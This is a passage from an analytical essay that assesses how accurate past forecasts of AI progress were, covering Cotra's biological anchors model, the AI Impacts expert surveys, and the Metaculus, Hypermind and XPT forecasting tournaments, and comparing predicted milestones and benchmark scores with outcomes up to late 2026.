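Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, there will eventually be enough of it to meet almost any requirement. Alexander thinks this objection has mattered little, because AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. The input with the largest error was the algorithmic forecast, which Nostalgebraist criticized in passing, remarking that it depended on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

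Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. He expected a new approach to AI that nobody could represent as a steady gain in efficiency. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts the mixed record of forecasts based on the brain's computing power. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which is much closer to current expectations than the forecast from Cotra's later and more elaborate model.

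Alexander thinks that no such shift had happened by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) counts test-time compute, which lets a model work for longer on each answer, as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the last. A commenter replies that test-time compute brought about two years of progress almost for free, but soon costs more than hiring people, so it does not change the long-run trend much. The disagreement is partly about how large a change must be to count as a new approach.

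The same post makes a more general point about multiplying uncertain numbers. If an estimate multiplies five numbers, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if the errors are all in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of about 32. Alexander notes that Cotra's errors were all in the same direction.

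One possible reason is social pressure. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that the prevailing mood may have largely decided the answer in advance, and that if the efficiency figure had been higher, Cotra would have changed something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. When she shortened her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress, so the model could have given an earlier date. Someone replied that she had only one usable efficiency study, and that her date would have been far too late even if she had adjusted its figure the other way. The calculation above mostly supports the reply. An adjustment of the same proportion in the other direction would have given a gain of 2.2-fold a year and a crossing time of 15.4 years, still almost four years too long. Social pressure remains possible, though, because if forecasters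 adjust the final date to what seems respectable, correcting a single input will not remove the bias.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing about two years after Cotra and with more data, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges. This criticism has held up well. In the simple calculation, changing only the yearly gain from 1.3-fold to threefold moves the crossing time by more than eight years, yet Alexander says Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

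## Surveys of AI researchers

Readers can check each input to Cotra's model separately. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has instead asked AI researchers directly when they expect particular developments to happen. Its *FAQ* lists four waves of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the December 2024 wave came out in September 2026.

None of the survey waves gave respondents a trend to start from. So once a milestone arrives, we can measure the total error of their forecasts, but we can't tell how much of it came from the trend and how much from their adjustment to it.

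### Who answered, and what the questions asked

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, a response rate of 21% according to Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%. For 2023, AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal, and paid respondents $50 each for a survey that took about 16 minutes. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

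*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the main account of the 2022 and 2023 waves. They compared samples of people who had and had not responded in 2023, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Highly cited authors were also less likely to respond. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the dates people gave for human-level AI, so the shortage of senior researchers probably didn't affect the results much. A bigger limitation may be that few respondents were practised forecasters. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

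Most of the questions about progress concern specific tasks, 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. Each respondent in 2023 was asked about only four, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year, even if the laboratory chooses not to. Some tasks are easy to judge, such as a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres. Others are harder to judge, such as a phone-banking system matching human operators without annoying customers more than they do.

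A few questions described the state of the art, sometimes with badly outdated information. In 2023 respondents still read that deep networks "currently" often needed hundreds of examples to learn a new kind of object, with references to papers from 2015 and 2016. Anyone who trusted such a description would have started their forecasts from too low a level of capability, even if they judged the rate of progress correctly.

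### How many answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can have a long tail, to each person's three pairs. This gives F_i(t), the probability that respondent i assigns to the milestone arriving within t years. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_n(t)]

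The headline date is the year in which the average curve, F(t), reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. If three people put their 50% dates 10, 20 and 500 years away, and each assumes a constant chance per year, the average curve reaches 50% after about 27 years. The middle respondent's answer is 20 years, and the mean of the three answers is 177 years.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers to the 2023 survey and got a median year of 2047, 2073 or 2110, depending on which questions he used and how he combined the responses.

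### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. Half named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Asking for probabilities generally produces later dates. In 2023, respondents asked this way put human-level AI 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those asked to name years. One possible reason is that the set periods, none shorter than ten years, lead people to think progress is slow.

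A second difference in wording had a larger effect. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. In 2023 the median forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two dates should be close together because occupations consist of tasks.

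Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them more aware of the obstacles to automation.

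The survey also contains something close to a baseline. Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If an area has covered a fraction f in T years, and continues at the same average rate, it will need another

T × (1 − f) / f

years. Someone who has seen 40% of the distance covered in 12 years would expect to wait another 18. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations when the survey asked directly. The direct forecasts are therefore slower than the respondents' own extrapolations, even though 60% said that progress in their area had sped up during their careers. This looks like damping, but some delay is reasonable because AI can't do every task until the slowest area catches up. The baseline is also each person's impression of past progress, with no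 measurements behind it.

These framing effects limit what we can call a bias. If machines became able to do every task and every occupation in 2060, the forecast for tasks would be 13 years too early and the forecast for occupations 56 years too late, although both came from the same survey. We can't learn much about the experts from an error unless it is larger than the gap between reasonable wordings or in the same direction under all of them. The forecast time until human-level AI differs by a factor of about two depending on whether the question asks for a year or a probability, and by a factor of nearly four depending on whether it asks about tasks or occupations.

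### How the medians shifted between waves

The two headline questions produced these dates:

| Wave | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) initially reported a date of 2059 for tasks, 37 years away. In 2016 the date had been 45 years away, so the expected wait shortened by eight years in six years. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the roughly 14 months before the 2023 survey, during which ChatGPT launched. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but that doesn't seem to explain the change, because researchers from the original two gave similar answers to the rest.

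The expected date for full automation moved 28 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier in the next one. If experts always underestimated progress and gradually learned from this, their dates should keep moving earlier. It is also hard to think of anything that happened in AI between 2016 and 2022 that would justify the delay. Different people answered each time (only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016), but much of the swing probably reflects how weakly held these opinions are.

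Predicted dates for narrower tasks also moved in both directions. Grace and colleagues compared predictions for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later. Between 2022 and 2023, predictions for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average change across all 32 was one year.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

By early 2023 enough time had passed to grade some of the 2016 milestones. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that 10 of the 32 had happened, and estimated that the experts' median forecasts had implied about nine. He then calculated a Brier score, the average of

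(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the milestone has happened and 0 if it hasn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19.

Levermore also tested whether a simple correction would have helped. Multiplying every expected wait by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, and dividing by 1.2 worsened it to 0.21. Multiplying or dividing by 1.5 gave a score of 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the dates among the milestones at random gave 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

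A score of 0.19 is still not very impressive. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would be met, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215. The score also depends on a few difficult judgments about which milestones were met. Levermore calls his judgments somewhat subjective and thinks the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. If he had counted one more as met, and the experts had given it a 10% chance, the score would have risen by 0.025, to about 0.21. Some of his other choices made the experts look worse than they were. For example, when 5.5 years fell between two dates they gave, he used the lower probability.

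Alexander, who graded the same list in 2023, thought the experts had been about right overall. He counted six milestones that came early and six that were late. Only one, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, was late enough to fall outside the experts' 90% range. But his verdicts also show how difficult the grading is. He marked two milestones, transcribing accented speech as well as a person and building a 3D model of a scene from a video, as met in his table for the 2016 survey but as still unmet in his table for the 2022 survey.

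Planned Obsolescence and Levermore both note that language and programming advanced faster than the experts had expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. These errors nearly cancel out when averaged. They resemble the errors in Harvey and Reimers' chart experiments, where people pulled both steep and shallow trends towards a familiar rate. Experts who expected moderate progress in every field would have underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in robotics.

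The date of the grading also affects the balance. Fifteen of the 32 milestones in Alexander's table have a 2016 median of exactly 2026. In 2023, six of those had already arrived early, and none could yet be late. If at least two of the other nine arrive by the end of 2026, more than half of the group will have come by its median date, and the experts will have been slightly too cautious about it. The nine include assembling any Lego set, winning the 5-kilometre race and writing a song good enough for the American Top 40.

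### The milestones that arrived soon after the 2022 survey

The 2022 respondents did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived by 2023, all before the median predicted date. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that soon.

Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. AI Impacts kept old milestones on the list to keep the survey waves comparable, and respondents still placed them years in the future. They expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. They may not have known about these results, or may have assumed that a survey would ask only about things that hadn't happened yet.

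That excuse doesn't apply to the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which the experts had expected to take four to ten years. One was giving good answers to questions with no agreed answer, which the median respondent had expected in 2032. Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which experts expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did.

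The nine failures are not all separate, since one model accounts for five of them. The lack of late milestones tells us little, because the earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024 and nothing could have been late by 2023. But there were too many surprises to dismiss as bad luck. If each of the 32 milestones had at most a 10% chance of arriving so soon, we would expect at most about three early arrivals, and there were eight.

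Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable and would choose the same one in any year. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, about half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept the same waiting time. His table also shows a strong preference for round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. Forecasts made this way can look like foresight if they happen to be right, as when AI became able to write high-school history essays in 2023, the year the 2016 respondents had given.

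### The milestones by late 2026

Alexander's gradings stop in 2023, but AI progress in mathematics has since settled or nearly settled two more milestones. The table gives the median dates from both surveys for some of the tasks with the clearest misses.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs from examples | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
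| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Almost certainly met by 2026 |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | At least partly met by 2026 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Provide phone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Unmet in 2023 |

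The Putnam verdict is inferred from FrontierMath. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the benchmark's first three tiers as a level above the Putnam, and AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. The verdict on theorems is less certain because the milestone's wording requires AI to routinely think of theorems as well as prove them. Solving famous problems that people have already stated meets only part of that requirement.

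The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning an open language model without help. METR's 2026 time horizons of 12 hours or more suggest that AI could probably do both before then.

The physical tasks are the best evidence of errors in the other direction, where respondents expected progress too early. By 2023, folding laundry was at least a year past the median date from the 2016 survey, and respondents in 2022 had pushed it back to 2027. AI Impacts added electrical wiring in a new house in 2023, and respondents gave it a much later date than most other tasks. On Grace and colleagues' chart, it is in the same late group as solving a Millennium Prize problem, which AI has now done before the wiring.

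### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-unsolved math problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human input. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers answered the December 2024 survey, and that their median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

That did not seem absurd at the time, because the best models could solve about 2% of FrontierMath. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes a feeling that the problems would be safe from AI for years and that scores would not pass 5%. Within months, scores were between 10% and 25%.

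On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the work took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

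The median was therefore about 28 years too late. The researchers expected a wait of 29 years, about 17 times the 21 months that the first solution took. Changing the wording of the question about human-level AI made a difference of only a factor of two or four, so framing alone is unlikely to explain the error. A median of 2054 does leave some chance of an early solution, about 4% within those 21 months if the researchers assumed a constant chance per year.

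Other forecasters were also too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on a standing panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who, in July 2025, predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

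It isn't possible to say how much of the survey's error came from the trend. No AI had solved a problem of this kind by December 2024, so respondents had no series to extrapolate and had to judge how progress on easier mathematics would carry over. Todd's account of his own forecast, a 7% chance by December 2027, illustrates two possible errors, both of which made his forecast too low. He underestimated how quickly FrontierMath scores would rise, which was an error about the trend. He also overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, so he made too large a further allowance for the difficulty of research.

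## Forecasting tournaments, 2019 to 2022

AI Impacts paid its 2023 respondents for finishing a short survey, whether or not their answers turned out to be right. Tournaments reward accuracy, usually with money, and participants usually give a full range of probabilities and have weeks or months to study the evidence. If carelessness caused most of the errors in the surveys, tournament forecasts should be much better. Three tournaments that began between 2019 and 2022 have now produced results on AI.

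### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single prediction. Forecasters competed for cash prizes by predicting outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 questions had clear outcomes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the combined prediction as it stood when each question closed.

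To look for bias, Prieto calculated where in each forecast the outcome fell:

u = F(x)

The value u = F(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome, x. If forecasts are calibrated, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they are usually too low, the values of u cluster near 1. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high u always meant progress was faster than forecast.

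Across all 69 questions, the values of u were spread about evenly, so they showed no sign of bias. Separating the questions by type changed this result.

| Type of question | Example | Forecasts of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a standard test | Too low |
| Compute | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chip | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a field of machine learning | Too high |
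| Economic indicators | Market value of a technology company | Slightly too high, but within chance |

In a regression, the difference between benchmarks and each of the other types was significant (p < 0.01). The errors cancelled out in the total, as they had in the 2016 survey, where progress in language exceeded expectations and progress in robotics fell short. Raising every forecast by the same proportion would have improved the benchmark forecasts and made the rest worse.

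These results are consistent with AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while its use and the attention it gets lag behind. Prieto doubts that the other questions measured this well. The compute questions included one on the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

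The prizes did not produce especially accurate forecasts. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which an even spread of probability over the question's whole range scores zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with a numerical answer, and about 30% of the forecasts scored no better than an even spread. Accuracy did not depend on how far ahead the forecast was made or how many people had contributed.

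When forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. Outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas with calibrated forecasts they would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The intervals were therefore too narrow on the low side, which would have reduced accuracy even with no overall bias.

An earlier analysis, published in July 2021 and summarised by Prieto, found slight, inconclusive signs across 64 resolved AI questions that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Prieto also scored a smaller series of questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 for a mix of its best forecasters and AI safety experts. The 34 resolved questions showed no evidence of bias, and the average score on numerical questions was 1.77. A reader in mid-2021 would have had no good reason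 to adjust forecasts of AI progress upward, and might have lowered them a little, just before the largest benchmark surprises.

### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

One of those surprises came in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened in August 2021. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with more going to the later dates.

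Two of the benchmarks were MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and MATH, a set of competition math problems that Steinhardt's group had published. The others tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the system. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
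| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered images (CIFAR-10, robust accuracy) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best scores in 2021 had been 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. Forecasters expected both scores to rise but underestimated how much. On the logit scale, they predicted a rise of 0.67 on MATH, and the actual rise was 2.61, so *a*, the ratio of predicted to actual change from a no-change forecast, was 0.26. For MMLU, *a* was 0.53.

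Their intervals were also too narrow. Both outcomes fell in the far tails of the combined forecasts, and Planned Obsolescence notes that participants had thought a MATH score above even 20% was extremely unlikely. Part of the reason was that Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the outcome without this limit. The limit had not affected his MATH forecast in the same way, and he thought the actual score of 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

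A second group of forecasters did no better on MATH, even though they could make their forecast as wide as they liked. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a team with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the score in 2026. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The MATH error was large partly because of timing. Google published its Minerva result, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the forecasts were due to resolve. One day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and anyone counting only whether forecasts were too high or too low would have recorded the opposite bias. When a series moves in jumps like this, a single date is a poor test of the central forecast, though it is a fair test of whether the interval was wide enough.

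Forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate. MATH was only months old, few systems had been tested on it, and its creators had written that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger. They thought that if this pattern continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms. Extending the published relationship would have given a low forecast, so much of the error came from the available baseline, and participants did at least forecast scores above the current one. They could have learned more from other new benchmarks. A commenter on the LessWrong copy cites LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. The commenter argues, with hindsight, that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance.

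Steinhardt thought that AI capabilities had advanced significantly faster than forecasters expected, and robustness to deliberate interference somewhat more slowly than they expected. He also thought that the typical machine-learning researcher would have been even less accurate than the contestants. In 2021, he had been surprised that the contestants expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because models had no hope of solving it. But hardly any researchers had recorded forecasts, so his only evidence for this was recollections and his own published comments.

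### Better forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of MATH and MMLU results for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the MATH outcome, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU outcome, 86.4%, was at the 66th, so he had been slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. The combined Metaculus forecast from the same day was a little better than his. Two outcomes are too few to establish anyone's calibration, but he had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether it was sound.

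For MATH, he looked at overall trends, listed possible improvements to Minerva, and estimated how many points each would add. He thought it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points, but the actual gain was larger. He had expected only some of the improvements on his list to happen, and most of them did. He had also forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data, and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. The 2023 record-holder, for example, was trained on far less mathematical text than Minerva.

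A forecaster's list of possible sources of improvement is probably too short in most cases, since nobody can include an improvement they haven't thought of. Steinhardt concluded that forecasters should leave room for "other" sources. This correction always moves the forecast toward faster progress, and the reason for it is a specific gap in the method rather than a feeling that progress usually beats expectations.

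Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second year. When Steinhardt checked in July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. He had estimated that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%, so developers could probably have beaten the median forecast immediately. The forecasters did better on MATH, where the outcome was within the range they forecast.

One participant in both this contest and the 2022 tournament suggested that Hypermind's charts had anchored less-informed forecasters to the current score by displaying it. The same person had declined to forecast MMLU after seeing GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Others argued in the comments about whether insiders in this position should forecast. If they don't, tournaments will lack the best-informed people when an unreleased model has done well, and the crowd's forecast will tend to be too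 low.

A forecaster could also have been right about what AI could do and still have scored badly because of the rules for counting results. By August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached 84.3% on MATH, but this did not count because the rules banned calculators. Another method would have added about 10 points to the 69.6%, but it did not count because it had used forbidden training data.

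### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest of the three tournaments, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, along with shorter-term developments in the same fields. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants forecast first alone and then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved others' forecasts.

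By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
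| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on all four, the superforecasters by more. The experts' forecast of 43.5% for QuALITY was reasonable, since events with that probability should happen often.

The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were even lower. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, though Minerva had just scored 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to predict Minerva, and that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about it before their first forecasts were due. By the end, the superforecasters' forecasts were much higher, and at least one participant had cited Steinhardt's first contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The experts' final median for 2024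 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95%, compared with his 97.5%. He attributes the difference to practice, since most new forecasters make such intervals too narrow.

The Olympiad question required a different kind of judgment because in 2022 there was no series of AI results to extrapolate. Participants had to decide how progress on easier tests would carry over to problems set for the world's best school-age mathematicians, as the researchers in the December 2024 survey later did for the Millennium Prize problems. The participants may have treated the easier tests and the Olympiad as more separate than they were. After the MATH result, a commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 post was surprised that the Metaculus date for an Olympiad gold medal had hardly moved.

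### Forecasts of spending and efficiency

Three other XPT questions covered inputs to AI: the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of image-recognition training. Participants often knew the past trend and wrote down why they departed from it, so we can see how they adjusted it. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with trends that Epoch AI estimated in 2023.

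| Input | Epoch AI's trend (80% interval) | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $60 million in 2023 | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 |
| Growth in spending per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Gain from algorithms per year | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |

The participants' ranges run from growth in the median 5th-percentile forecast to growth in the median 95th-percentile forecast, so they are not quite comparable with Epoch AI's. "Experts" here includes specialists in other risks because few AI specialists answered these questions.

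For algorithms, participants started from the same measurement as Cotra, the 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019. One team extended it and got a 382-fold gain over the 2012 model by 2024 and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030. That trend is about 1.7-fold a year, which equals the top of the experts' range and exceeds the superforecasters' entire range, so both groups clearly damped it. One team argued that such a rate is hard to sustain and that "such levels usually revert to the mean". Others pointed out that nobody was submitting new results to the public list of efficient models, or that researchers might prefer accuracy to efficiency. These last two reasons are specific to this measure, so they could hold for image classifiers even if algorithms for language models improved much faster.

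Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Starting from $60 million in 2023, even growth at the low end of Epoch AI's range would give about $465 million. In a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra still thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

The participants had a sensible reason to distrust extrapolation here. An older trend, which one team took from AI Impacts, implied that the largest experiment in 2021 should have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost only about $4.6 million. Several teams thought that costs had levelled off at around $10 million. They also expected technology companies to cut budgets, suitable text to run short, and cheaper computation to offset the growth in model size. So they rejected a trend that had been much too steep, but their forecasts stayed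 close to the latest figure and were too low. In a companion post on Cotra's inputs, Hadshar remarks that some XPT forecasts were already inaccurate by 2023, although the participants made them after Cotra's and for an earlier date.

Discussion seems to have made the spending forecasts worse. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's article who looked at the full results notes that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and then lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. Another commenter took this as evidence of groupthink among superforecasters, who in that commenter's experience seemed to defer to each other a lot.

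These adjustments have large effects in a long-range model. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gives a median date for transformative AI of 2036 with the extrapolated trends, 2052 with the experts' figures, and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input, followed closely by algorithmic progress.

The participants' overall forecasts for transformative AI, meaning a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, were later still. With their own figures as inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 for superforecasters and 65% for experts. When asked directly in a survey after the tournament, they gave 3.75% and 16%. The participants could reasonably reject the model if they doubted that enough computation would produce such growth. But the gap is much too large to explain by the damping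 of individual trends, and correcting those trends would not bring the overall forecasts close to the model's.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The same people overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove a total of 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual total was 0.01 million.

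General pessimism about technology does not explain these errors. Neither does a failure to understand exponential growth, since participants predicted rapid growth in both climate forecasts. One possible explanation is that government targets and company announcements set high expectations for hydrogen and carbon capture, whereas AI benchmarks had few public targets in 2022. This would also fit the solar record, where published plans were cautious and costs fell faster than expected, but the tournament wasn't designed to test it.

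Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which happened to be right in this case. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

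### Participants and simple algorithms

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with two algorithms. One predicted that each quantity would stay at its latest value, and the other continued the current trend. Individual forecasters, expert or not, did not beat either algorithm. The participants did beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

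The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend. A median removes only the errors that differ between people, so a good part of the individuals' inaccuracy must have been random. Much of what an expert's adjustment adds to a trend is such noise, and a reader can remove some of it by using several experts instead of one, even without knowing the direction of the bias.

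The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions. Many concerned rare events that did not happen, and others concerned quantities that change slowly. Rare events favour the no-change forecast for reasons that have little to do with skill. If ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance, a well-informed participant forecasts 5% for each, and the algorithm forecasts zero. There is a 60% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the algorithm gets a perfect score and wins. The participant wins if even one event occurs, but that may take a long time in a tournament with few resolved questions.

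The overall comparison covers bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, so it can't show whether participants would have done better by extrapolating AI trends. On the Olympiad, predicting no change would have been wrong. Steinhardt's contest allows a rough check of the trend for two of the benchmarks. The table extrapolates scores one year beyond June 2022, assuming they keep rising at the same rate on the logit scale. One version measures that rate from the benchmark's introduction (September 2020 for MMLU and January 2021 for MATH), and the other from the start of the contest in August 2021.

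| Benchmark | June 2022 | Trend from introduction | Trend from August 2021 | Outcome, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68% | 79% | 87% | 86.4% |
| MATH | 50.3% | 86% | 95% | 69.6% |

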